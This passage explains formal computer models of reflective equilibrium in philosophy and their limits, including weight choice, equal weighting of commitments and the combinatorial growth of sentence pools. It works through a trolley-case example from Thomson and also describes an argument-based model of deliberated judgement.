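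Someone must also supply the logical relations. Beisbart and colleagues suggest building background theories into them, so that "consistent" means consistent with what we know from other subjects. This brings the model closer to wide equilibrium, but the person can't revise the background theories as she goes. She can't revise her logic either, so the model can't be used to test a rule such as modus ponens.

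The weights are harder to choose, because people who use the method informally never state them. Beisbart and colleagues consider whether the method itself requires particular weights, whether the weights depend on the topic, or whether each person sets her own. They suggest looking for the weights that give the most plausible results, but this requires judging which results are plausible. If each person sets her own weights, two people with the same commitments can both follow the method correctly and reach different conclusions.

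The model also gives all starting commitments equal weight, so a person's firmest conviction counts no more than a passing hunch. The program does not check whether any commitment is credible in its own right. Beisbart and colleagues say that degrees of confidence would be easy to add, but someone would have to supply those numbers too.

The number of sentences is a practical limit. Twenty sentences allow about 3.5 billion sets of commitments, and Freivogel notes that carefully applying the method to a real philosophical problem can easily involve more than a hundred statements. Changing one sentence at a time makes larger pools of sentences manageable, but then nobody can check whether the result is the best overall.

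### Applying the models to real judgements

None of these simulations used judgements collected from real people, and none involved a language model. The closest is a small example that Freivogel takes from Tanja Rechnitzer's reconstruction of an article on trolley cases by Judith Jarvis Thomson. The person starts with three judgements:

- A judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages.
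- A bystander may divert the trolley from five people to one.
- A bystander must not push a man off a bridge to save five.

The pool also contains the principle that a person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else. The program adopts this principle and reverses the judgement about diverting the trolley. Thomson reached the same conclusion in her article. Many people would rather keep the original judgement and look for a different principle, but the pool doesn't contain one.

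Olivier Cailloux and Yves Meinard have proposed a formal alternative that is easier to test on people. It models a person's "deliberated judgement", roughly the claims she would still accept after considering all the arguments for and against them. The model represents which arguments she thinks support a claim and which counter-arguments she thinks defeat them, rather than scoring whole systems of belief. A researcher can test a claim about someone's deliberated judgement by presenting her with the arguments and checking whether she responds as predicted.

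This approach needs no weights for simplicity or faithfulness, and the person decides for herself whether an argument succeeds. But someone still has to find the arguments, and an argument nobody has thought of might still defeat a claim that survives every one on the list.
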